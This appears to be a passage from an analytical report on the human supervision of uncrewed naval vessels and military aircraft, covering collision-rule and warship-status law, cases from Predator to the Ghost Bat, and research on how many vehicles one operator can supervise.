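Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every vessel, including naval vessels, to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The look-out must be good enough to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Governments may adapt the lights, shapes and sound signals of a ship with an unusual construction or purpose, but the regulations contain no similar exception for the look-out.

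Rule 5 doesn't specify where the person keeping the look-out must be. Someone ashore who watches cameras and listens to microphones could arguably satisfy it, if the picture is good enough and the person can act on it. But the rule requires a look-out "at all times", which would take a lot of bandwidth and staff. If six cameras cover the horizon at 2 megabits per second each, one ship needs 12 megabits per second, and ten ships need 120. Each ship would also need somebody watching around the clock, which would cancel most of the reduction in staff. Remote look-out therefore fits the rule best when supervision isn't sparse.

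A ship with a six-hour contact interval can comply only if software counts as a look-out. The purpose of the rule supports this reading. Software can combine radar, cameras and infrared sensors, doesn't get tired, and may detect a small boat before a sailor would. Human look-outs also fail. When the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship in 2017, killing seven sailors, its look-outs were watching only the port side, and the container ship approached from starboard.

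Opponents can reasonably reply that Rule 5 lists "sight and hearing" separately from "all available means", which suggests that the drafters wanted human senses as well as instruments. The appraisal it requires also involves judgement, such as noticing that a yacht's crew has seen nothing and is about to turn. The rule applies continuously, so software that copes with 99 per cent of encounters isn't keeping a proper look-out in the remaining 1 per cent.

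No international tribunal has settled the question. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency responsible for shipping, reviewed its treaties in 2021. The issues it listed for resolution included the meaning of "master" and "crew" and the status of remote operators. It is working on a code for autonomous ships, but the code covers merchant shipping and wouldn't settle the question for navies.

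In its sea trials, the US Navy treats perceiving and avoiding other vessels as an ability that software can demonstrate. The trials are sensible evidence of safety, but the Navy's own test can't settle what the law requires. The legal question is harder when a ship is ordered to stop transmitting. It then sends no pictures, so nobody ashore can keep a look-out for it, and it complies with Rule 5 only if its software keeps the look-out the rule requires. A navy could reduce the problem by having people watch the cameras in busy straits and relying on software in open ocean, but after a collision in open ocean it would still have to argue about Rule 5's requirement of a look-out "at all times".

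### Is a crewless ship a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by four conditions. The ship must:

- belong to a state's armed forces
- bear the external marks of a warship of its nationality
- be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list
- have a crew under regular armed forces discipline

A crewless naval ship can easily meet the first two conditions. The United States hasn't joined the convention, but it is a party to a 1958 treaty with a very similar definition.

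The ship meets the other two only if it can be commanded and crewed remotely. A ship with nobody aboard has no crew on a literal reading, but on a functional reading the sailors in Port Hueneme are its crew and their commander is its commanding officer. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations takes the functional view and accepts that the officer and crew may work remotely. This fits the purpose of the definition, which is to make a state answerable for its armed ships through an officer and a chain of discipline.

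The functional reading becomes harder to apply as the number of ships per officer grows. According to Davidson, Lieutenant Commander Chris Rodman was the first commanding officer of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12, which operated several vessels. A division commander isn't obviously in command of each ship the way a captain is. The Navy could formally resolve this by naming a responsible officer for each vessel, but if that officer sent a single input in 26 hours, critics could fairly ask whether the officer had exercised any command.

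Contractors pose a more direct problem because their employees aren't normally under armed forces discipline. A vessel they operate would have difficulty meeting the fourth condition, even if remote crews count as crews. The arrangement Gassler and Trinque described might suit survey or supply work, but it would be a poor choice for a vessel that carries missiles.

Other states may not board or seize a warship on the high seas, and the convention gives the same protection to other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. An uncrewed naval vessel could therefore be immune even if it does not legally count as a warship. In 2016, a Chinese navy boat seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines. The United States claimed sovereign immunity, and China returned the glider five days later. In September 2022, an Iranian frigate picked up two uncrewed US surface vessels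 in the Red Sea and released them the next day.

Both China and Iran gave the safety of shipping as a reason for seizing uncrewed vessels. A vessel with nobody aboard can look abandoned or dangerous, and it has no crew to object when another navy tows it away. Its supervisor may not learn of the seizure until the next contact. The vessel may be legally immune from seizure, but the supervisor has few ways to defend it while it is being taken.

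Warship status matters most when a vessel fights, because on the traditional view only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea or capture enemy merchant ships. Some lawyers avoid the question of whether Ukraine's explosive boats are warships by treating them as weapons, closer to long-range torpedoes than to ships. That makes sense for a 5.5-metre boat that a pilot steers into its target, but it would be much less convincing for Seahawk, which is designed to run for months, return and carry different equipment on its next voyage.

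## How are military aircraft supervised in practice?

A ship can usually slow down and wait if its supervisor is slow to answer, but a fixed-wing aircraft can only circle, and it travels much further while a person decides. The merchant crews in the pirate scenario had about 15 minutes of warning. In that time, a ship at 25 knots covers about 6 nautical miles and a jet at 450 knots covers more than 110.

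Air combat can leave far less time than that. Two fighters 30 nautical miles apart, closing at a combined 1,000 knots, meet in 108 seconds. Suppose a supervisor has contact with an uncrewed fighter once a minute and needs 20 seconds to answer, and a decision must be made within 30 seconds. The formula used earlier for ships gives a (30 − 20)/60, or about 17 per cent, probability of a timely answer. A rate of contact that would be very frequent for a ship on patrol is therefore sparse for an aircraft in combat.

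Most flights last hours, so an air force can have somebody watch the whole of one. An aircraft with a six-hour contact interval would often land before its first check-in. Endurance is therefore a weaker reason to leave aircraft unwatched than it is for ships. The stronger reasons are jamming and the wish to have one person direct several aircraft.

### The Predator and Global Hawk

The US Air Force's Predator, retired in 2018, needed a crew at the controls throughout its flight. A pilot with a stick and throttle flew it from a ground station, often in Nevada while the aircraft was over Afghanistan or Iraq, and a sensor operator aimed its cameras. The satellite link added a delay of a second or more, which is too long for landing a light aircraft in a crosswind, so a second crew near the runway handled take-off and landing by direct radio. According to DARPA's *CODE*, a project page from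 the 2010s, most uncrewed aircraft of the time needed a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, and many analysts to support them.

Supervising a Predator takes a lot of people, but it lets them change their minds after firing. The aircraft's Hellfire missile homes in on a laser spot, which the sensor operator usually kept on the target until impact. If a bystander walked into view, the operator could sometimes steer the missile onto empty ground by moving the spot, except in the last few seconds.

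Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft that can stay up for more than 30 hours, has no control stick for its pilot. Before take-off, planners load a route and instructions for emergencies such as engine failure. The aircraft then taxis, takes off, flies the route and lands by itself. The pilot watches its progress, talks to air traffic controllers and changes the route with a keyboard and mouse. This is supervisory control, but it isn't sparse, because the pilot is in contact for nearly the whole flight.

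Two accidents in 1999 illustrate the risks of this arrangement. In March, a Global Hawk crashed in California after receiving a flight-termination command that staff at another test range had sent while checking their own equipment. In December, another landed normally and then accelerated on the ground, because its mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots. It ran off the pavement and its nose gear collapsed. Someone steering by hand would have known that no aircraft taxis at 155 knots, but the person monitoring this one had a few seconds to realise that the software was correctly carrying out a plan with an obvious error in it.

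### Flying by command: the X-47B and MQ-25A

The US Navy used the same method on aircraft carriers, where there is less room for error. In July 2013 its experimental X-47B, which the Navy never armed, made the first arrested landing by an uncrewed jet on a carrier. An operator gave commands such as "land", and the software flew the approach. On a later approach that day, the software detected a fault in a navigation computer, and the aircraft went to an airfield ashore. In 2015 it refueled in flight from a tanker.

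The MQ-25A Stingray, a tanker that will refuel carrier fighters, works in a similar way. Boeing's *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026) explains that the Navy's "air vehicle pilots" set waypoints, then press buttons to make the aircraft taxi, take off or land. The onboard software operates the engine and control surfaces. The first of the Navy's own MQ-25As flew for two hours on 25 April 2026, and Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026) reports another flight by July.

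In this report's terms, the pilot is in the loop for takeoff, because the aircraft doesn't take off until somebody presses a button. While the aircraft follows its route, the pilot is on the loop and can change the route. Boeing describes the person as being "on the decision-making loop", which fits the flight but not the takeoff.

If the Stingray loses its link, it returns to the airfield it left and lands. Boeing's engineers repeatedly cut communications in laboratory tests to verify this, but those tests can't show how well it would work in a war at sea. A carrier at 30 knots moves 60 nautical miles in two hours, so the returning aircraft needs the ship's new position, and the ship may be keeping radio silence. If enemy jamming sends the tanker home, fighters that needed its fuel may also not have enough to get back.

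### CODE: one person and a group of aircraft

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed to let one mission commander direct all the aircraft in a mission over links that an enemy was disrupting. The aircraft would share information, assess their situation and recommend what the group should do next. The commander would approve or reject the recommendation, which takes far less link capacity than piloting the aircraft.

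DARPA tested sparse supervision in stages on the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small propeller-driven drone. According to DARPA (2018), early flights at China Lake, California, used CODE software to control each aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a harder three-week series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones received objectives from a human commander, then searched for and attacked targets behind simulated air defences. The testers denied them communications and GPS for extended periods, and the aircraft continued without live human direction.

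CODE's final demonstration, at Yuma in February 2019, consisted of four runs with six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft completed their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Previously, an aircraft that lost its link fell back on its last programmed mission. With CODE, a group could respond to new threats and targets it encountered after losing its link.

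The tests are good evidence that several aircraft could coordinate without a person, but much weaker evidence of how often this would succeed, because DARPA's announcements give no success rates. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to suit them. If it did so by slowing the threats rather than shortening the distances, the software had much more time to respond than it would in combat.

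The scenario that CODE was built for also lacks the supervisor's approval. In the 2018 tests at Yuma, aircraft without communications made simulated attacks on "pop-up" targets, meaning ones that weren't in the plan, so nobody could have approved a particular attack. A commander could have authorised a class of targets beforehand, such as a certain type of missile launcher, and DARPA did say that CODE aircraft would engage targets under established rules of engagement. But the software would still have had to identify a particular object as one of those launchers and attack it. In a real strike, that would fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. Because the attacks were simulated, DARPA could test this behaviour without settling whether a commander should use it.

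### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and missiles. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The "Y" marks a prototype, and the Air Force drops it for production aircraft. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026 and wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

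Flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable, and mission software turns a person's order into manoeuvres. The Air Force buys the mission software separately, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) lists Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace as competing to supply it. A common interface lets one company's mission software run on another's aircraft. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the company's older Avenger drone switched between two companies' software in mid-flight in 2025. Interchangeable software avoids dependence on one supplier, but the same order could produce different behaviour after a switch, so the supervisor would have to know which program was running.

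People have so far supervised these aircraft mostly from the ground. In February 2026, an operator at a ground console switched a YFQ-42A to Collins's mission software and successfully sent it commands for more than four hours. This is encouraging, but General Atomics hasn't published how many commands the operator sent or how long the aircraft flew between them. In April, Air Force personnel used a rugged laptop to load plans into a YFQ-44A, start its taxi and take-off, and give it new tasks in flight, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. Ordinary service members, rather than engineers or test pilots, ran every flight in that exercise.

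A supervisor can do nothing useful about some failures. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An aircraft that close to the ground has seconds to recover, and a supervisor who directs it with buttons has no stick to fly it manually. The company resumed flights in May after safety reviews and software changes.

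The Air Force also wants fighter pilots to direct these aircraft from the cockpit. Early in October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, giving it high-level orders that its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types that summer, but their pilots hadn't controlled the uncrewed aircraft, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*. The October flight showed that the arrangement can work with one aircraft. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force didn't disclose the manoeuvres, tasks or software, so it isn't clear how much the pilot had to specify.

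A pilot flying nearby can use a short link, which is harder to jam than one to a distant ground station, but must also fly a fighter. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an Avenger using a tablet. A General Atomics executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying and fighting is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. A second test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22. A better display reduces the attention each order requires, but each additional aircraft uses up some of the attention saved.

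### Who decides to fire?

A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, the first missile shot by one of these US aircraft. Trevithick (2026) quotes Anduril's account in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The aircraft took off, Anduril's software received data on a target's position and movement, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired. Anduril described the strike as "beyond-line-of-sight" but didn't say where the operator was.

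The test was more limited than "live fire" suggests. The target was digital, and *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile was "tracking the target". Both accounts can be true if the missile had a working motor and guidance but no warhead. Either way, the test shows that an operator's order can reach a missile, but not whether the operator or the software would notice that a target was actually an airliner.

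Official statements about authority are harder to reconcile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) promises that the decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator, who "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". In the same release, General Dale White says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Whether both are true depends on how broad the parameters are. A pilot might give any of these orders:

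- Fire at this aircraft now.
- Fire at this aircraft when you have a good shot.
- Fire at any of these four aircraft, in whatever order works best.
- Fire at any hostile fighter that enters this area in the next ten minutes.

Each order lets the software decide more than the one before. The first three fit the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which allows a person to select either individual targets or a specific group of them. Under the fourth, the software selects the target, but an official could still say that the pilot defined the parameters and decided to use force. The July shot resembled the first or second order. The published accounts don't indicate that the Air Force plans to use the fourth, but White's wording would cover it.

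A radio link also can't guarantee supervision "at all times." A pilot might order the aircraft to attack when it has a good shot, then lose the link to jamming ten seconds later. If the aircraft holds fire, an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the link. If it fires, the pilot selected the target but could no longer call off the attack. The Air Force's account of the July test doesn't address this case.

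General Atomics followed with its own shot in November, when a YFQ-42 released an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* describes the bay's benefits but does not identify who ordered the shot. Both types were due to fly in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. Outsiders would learn more about supervision from how the Air Force divides control between ground operators and pilots in that exercise than from another missile launch.

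### Australia's Ghost Bat

Australia has published a fuller account of who held authority during a test. In December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, shot down a fighter-sized target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing (2025), the Ghost Bat and two crewed aircraft took off from separate places. An operator aboard one of them, an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and mission crew, took charge of the Ghost Bat once it was airborne. The other, an F/A-18F fighter, found and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

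With this arrangement, the fighter crew could concentrate on flying and finding the target while someone at a console handled the uncrewed aircraft and the decision to fire. But the E-7A is large, valuable and easy to see on radar, so it probably has to stay well back from a capable enemy. The Ghost Bat would then depend on a longer link.

Boeing called the test an "autonomous weapon engagement", and its Australian managing director called the Ghost Bat an autonomous aircraft. In US terms, the weapon was semi-autonomous, because a person authorised an attack on a target that people had already identified. According to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, Boeing and the government haven't released the full control scheme or the sensor chain used in the final moments before launch. It is therefore unclear how much the Ghost Bat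 could have done differently after receiving permission.

Turkey had fired missiles from its Kizilelma drone earlier the same month, one of them at a real target drone. As these aircraft become more common, the US Air Force's policy on weapon release won't determine how other countries use theirs.

### Aircraft that become weapons

Some uncrewed aircraft attack by flying into their targets. The oldest well-known example that selects its own target is Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, people choose an area and load the characteristics of the radars to attack. Harpy flies to the area and circles. When its seeker detects a matching signal, Harpy dives at the source and explodes. No operator approves the attack or can call it off.

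The crew that launches Harpy selects a kind of target, a place and a period of time, but may not know which radar it will hit or whether there is one to hit. Harpy's seeker responds to radio emissions and cannot detect whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a hospital. The crew may still be able to predict the result well if the area is small and soldiers have just surveyed it. Predictions get worse as the area grows and the search goes on, because radars and civilians can move. Harop, a later weapon from the same company, has a camera and a link, so an operator can choose the target and abort the dive.

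Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine started out under constant manual control, with a pilot steering each one into its target using live video, much as pilots steer Ukraine's attack boats. The link tends to fail near the target, because soldiers put jammers on vehicles and because trees and hills block the signal when the drone flies low. Developers on both sides have therefore added software for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone into it even if the pilot's video stops.

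At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. During that time nobody can respond if a soldier raises a white flag or an ambulance pulls up alongside. That is a real loss of control, but the pilot chose the target, saw its surroundings moments earlier and could predict roughly where the drone would strike. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and often hasn't seen its target at all. (Some Ukrainian and Russian units avoid the problem by using drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact.)

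Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argue that a criticism of one military system doesn't always apply to another. The distinction matters here, but a software update could erase it. If smoke hides the marked tank and the tracker loses it, a drone that flies on towards the last known position is finishing the pilot's attack, while one that searches for anything that looks like a tank and hits the first match has chosen a new target, which could be a different tank or a farmer's tractor. The two drones would look identical from outside, and a manufacturer could sell either feature as "terminal guidance".

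An aircraft that is out of contact may still be attacking a target that people chose. Ukraine's long-range drones can fly for hours to a Russian oil refinery whose coordinates people loaded before take-off, although it may be impossible to recall them during the flight.

### Contact, time and authority compared

| Aircraft | Contact with a person | Last chance to intervene | Who selects the target |
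|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Continuous | Seconds before the missile hits | The crew |
| Global Hawk | Nearly continuous | Throughout the flight, if the link works | Nobody; unarmed |
| MQ-25A | Available throughout the flight | Until the link fails, when it returns to base | Nobody; built as a tanker |
| CODE test aircraft | Intermittent, with long outages | Before the link fails | The commander for planned targets; the software for pop-up ones (simulated) |
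| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Interval undisclosed | Undisclosed; at least until the order to engage | A human operator, by official policy |
| Ghost Bat | Interval undisclosed | At least until the E-7A's authorisation | People aboard the crewed aircraft |
| Harpy | None after launch | Launch | The software, within an area and radar type that people set |
| Attack drone with last-stretch software | Continuous until the link fails | Often seconds before impact | The pilot, unless the software searches for a replacement |

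These aircraft are usually in close to continuous contact with their operators until jamming, terrain or a deliberate design choice cuts the link, and contact may not return before the flight ends. None is designed to check in every few hours, as a patrol ship might be. For an armed aircraft, the terms of the last order therefore matter more than the average time between contacts. A YFQ-44A with a perfect link and permission to attack any hostile fighter in an area would have more discretion over the use of force than a drone sent to strike a refinery that nobody has contacted for six hours.

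## How many vehicles can one person supervise, and how well?

A fighter pilot with one uncrewed wingman can respond to its requests as soon as flying their own aircraft allows. A supervisor with a dozen vessels may be busy with one when another requests help, or may not notice the request. Navies and air forces want each person to direct many vehicles, so they need to know how many a person can handle before vehicles have to wait for help and the supervisor's decisions get worse.

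### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. A robot's performance tends to fall after its user turns to something else. Neglect time (NT) is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time (IT) is how long the user must then attend to the robot to restore its performance.

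These two times give an estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively:

1. A vehicle that runs alone for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of attention repeats a cycle of NT + IT minutes.
2. It therefore takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the supervisor's time.
3. *N* such vehicles take up *N* times as much, and the total can't exceed all the time the supervisor has.
4. The largest possible *N* is (NT + IT)/IT, which equals NT/IT + 1.

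If a vehicle can run alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 18/2 + 1, or ten vehicles. The supervisor helps the first vehicle from minute 0 to 2, the second from minute 2 to 4, and so on until the tenth, from minute 18 to 20, when the first needs help again. The calculation assumes that the vehicles are identical and work independently, that the supervisor notices every problem immediately and never rests, and above all that no two vehicles need help at once.

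Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots. They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and timing the user's hands on the controls would miss it. The user has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan its next action and turn the plan into commands. The first two steps get harder with more robots. If that lengthens each intervention from 2 minutes to 3, the fan-out in the example drops from ten to seven.

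A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down. If halving a search ship's speed doubles its neglect time to 36 minutes, one person can supervise 19 ships instead of ten, but the 19 slower ships search slightly less water than ten at full speed. Neglect time also depends on the minimum acceptable performance someone chooses, so a navy can lengthen it by lowering that minimum without changing the ship.

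More capable software can make supervision harder. A robot that accepts orders in formal logic may run alone for much longer, but writing them may take its user so long that the gain disappears. Even the one-sentence search order discussed earlier required several decisions.

In the invented patrol, each ship gets 15 minutes of contact every six hours, so neglect time is 345 minutes and the fan-out is 24 ships per staffed console. Staffing that console all day takes three people on eight-hour watches, which leaves eight ships per person.

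### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the formula because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. They distinguish waiting in a queue while the supervisor helps another vehicle from waiting because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. A vehicle also waits while the supervisor works out what to do about it, but they count that as part of interaction time. With the queueing and unnoticed time added together as waiting time (WT), the estimate becomes

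fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If the vehicles in the example wait an average of 4 minutes, the estimate falls from ten vehicles to 18/(2 + 4) + 1, or four.

This formula counts waiting against capacity because a delay can cause a failure when a mission is urgent. Under the original formula, which budgets only time, the supervisor could fit in twelve vehicles that each wait 4 minutes, because waiting lengthens each vehicle's cycle to 24 minutes and it asks for help less often. But each vehicle would spend a sixth of its time waiting in a degraded state. Cummings and Mitchell offer their result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

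The length of the wait also depends on the number of vehicles. Suppose that each vehicle needs help at random, on average 18 minutes after it last received any, and that each intervention takes 2 minutes on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives these results for one supervisor. (The model lets both times vary widely around their averages.)

| Vehicles | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out calculated with that wait |
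|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 0.7 minutes | 7.6 |
| 6 | 56% | 1.4 minutes | 6.2 |
| 8 | 71% | 2.5 minutes | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 |

With ten vehicles, random timing alone produces the 4-minute wait, even though the supervisor has some free time. With four vehicles, the wait is well under a minute, so the same formula gives nearly eight vehicles. A waiting time measured with one number of vehicles therefore doesn't hold for another. In this example, the formula and the queue match at about six vehicles, without counting problems the supervisor fails to notice.

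Random timing is still an optimistic assumption, because vehicles that share a network or an enemy can all need help at the same moment. If the 24 boats that lost contact in the Starlink outage had come back online together and each had needed 2 minutes of the same person's attention, the average wait would have been 23 minutes and the longest 46.

Averages also obscure what a supervisor does. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that neglect time and interaction time are too crude to predict much of a vehicle's behaviour. They instead model how a vehicle's state changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator picks. That choice can matter a great deal if, for example, one ship is about to enter a minefield and another has a fault in a spare camera, but the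 average interaction time is the same whichever ship the supervisor attends to first.

### Experiments with busy supervisors

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had people supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles and redirect them in flight. People could manage up to 12, but their performance fell with 16. The missiles flew themselves, so the operator mainly had to decide which one to send to a new target. Twelve is therefore a reasonable figure for that task, but not for supervising vehicles that also encounter fishing fleets or break down.

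That experiment is one of several behind the common rule of thumb that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the queueing example, the supervisor passes that point with eight vehicles. According to Cummings and Mitchell, simulations up to 2008 had shown operators controlling from one to 12 aircraft and from one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were.

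For their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people aged 20 to 42. Nine were officers or officer cadets and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a drone in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. They did this in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

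The researchers varied how much the computer helped, with three people at each level:

- Manual: the schedule appeared as a table of text.
- Passive: the same information appeared as a coloured timeline.
- Active: the computer also highlighted periods when the operator would be too busy, and recommended changes.
- Superactive: the computer armed and fired weapons by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

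The longest waits happened because people didn't notice that an aircraft needed them. These averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds for the operator to find and send a solution. Some participants left an aircraft circling because they had forgotten to fire, and others let one fly into a danger zone. Including waiting time cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of help.

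Even at the superactive level, where the operator had least to do, the cut was 36 per cent. This matters for any system that relies on a veto, because an operator who hasn't noticed an aircraft heading into danger may also miss a countdown. But the experiment measured only waiting and didn't test whether people vetoed the right attacks.

The most surprising result came from the active level, where the recommendations were meant to spread out the work, but people fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. When there were many changes of plan, their aircraft waited longer in the queue than those at the passive or superactive level. With only three people at each level, one person's habits could account for much of this difference, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more reliable, since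 it held in both sessions.

### Swarms and underground robots

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, developed swarms of small aircraft and ground robots for use in cities. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker report on the programme's final field exercise, at a US Army training site. One commander directed a swarm of about 100 robots while the team recorded signs of workload. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

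The commander could direct a hundred robots, far more than in the earlier experiments, because the orders went to groups. Spending just ten seconds on each robot in turn would have taken nearly 17 minutes. The fan-out formula doesn't describe this arrangement, and Crandall and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their model. The exercise is good evidence that one person can launch and redirect a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can judge what each robot is doing. The commander also came from the team that built the system, and presumably knew it better than an ordinary soldier would.

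The underground robots described earlier are a smaller but clearer case. With four robots and five interventions in 60 minutes, the supervisor intervened once for every 48 robot-minutes. If each intervention had taken 2 minutes, the fan-out formula would give a misleading figure of 24 robots, because the supervisor had other work that would grow with every extra robot, even if none needed steering. According to Biggie and colleagues, the supervisor also checked the robots' reports of objects they had found, and could correct an object's type or location before submitting it for a score.

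The low number of interventions was also partly the team's choice. *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021), notes that some rivals relied heavily on their supervisor to coordinate the robots. The number of interventions therefore depends on how a team divided the work between supervisor and robots, as well as on how much help the robots needed.

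### Long, quiet shifts

Sparse supervision usually gives people too little to do for most of a shift. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, using a four-hour simulation that called for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the screen as the hours passed. But their reactions to system prompts generally got faster, so a quick response doesn't prove that someone was paying attention beforehand.

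*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis from the same laboratory, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time, in a mock control room. Software failures left complete data for only 30 of them. Each person supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Participants could read, eat, talk or use the internet on a second screen, while cameras recorded where they were looking.

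Hart planned to compare three levels of workload, with people busy for about 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the time. But everyone moved towards the same level, 11.4 per cent on average, by giving the vehicles extra instructions. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have done worse with even less to do. It does suggest that bored supervisors look for work, which could be harmful if their extra instructions disrupt a plan that was going well. In Hart's data, busier people did better at searching and destroying but hindered the software's tracking of targets.

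Distraction did not always lead to a poor score. The best performer was distracted for only about 10 per cent of the session, but the second-best scored just 1 per cent lower while regularly switching between the simulation and other things. The 2013 abstract reports that this person was distracted for almost a third of the time, whereas *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, gives about 45 per cent. The higher figure fits better with the abstract's statement that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

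This is encouraging for sparse supervision, since it suggests that people can do well without watching a screen all night. But the simulation prompted people at regular intervals, and no real lives depended on their decisions. Someone who checks in every few minutes could respond to those prompts and still miss a single unprompted sign that a ship had misidentified a yacht as a warship.

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that Predator shifts can last up to 12 hours, three times as long as the experiment. It also quotes a former squadron commander who said crews might watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or months.

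### Coming back after hours away

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose situation awareness when they have too much to do, because tasks compete for attention, and when they have too little, because they become bored and complacent. Sparse contact is a third cause. Supervisors receive no news between contacts, so their picture of the ship gets steadily more out of date, however attentive they are.

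Suppose a ship reports at 06:00 that it has been following a possible submarine since 00:40, and the supervisor has to decide whether it should continue. The report gives the ship's position and a confidence of 70 per cent, but the supervisor also needs to know what that figure is based on, whether the contact has behaved like a submarine, which other vessels are nearby and whose waters lie ahead. Someone who had watched all night would already know most of this.

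Olsen and Goodrich call catching up "context acquisition", and think it is probably the largest limit on fan-out, no matter how capable the robots are. It gets harder when the robots differ, because the user has to recall what each one can do as well as where it is. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz therefore analysed the time to acquire situation awareness as well as the time to intervene, to find out whether one operator could control several self-driving vehicles.

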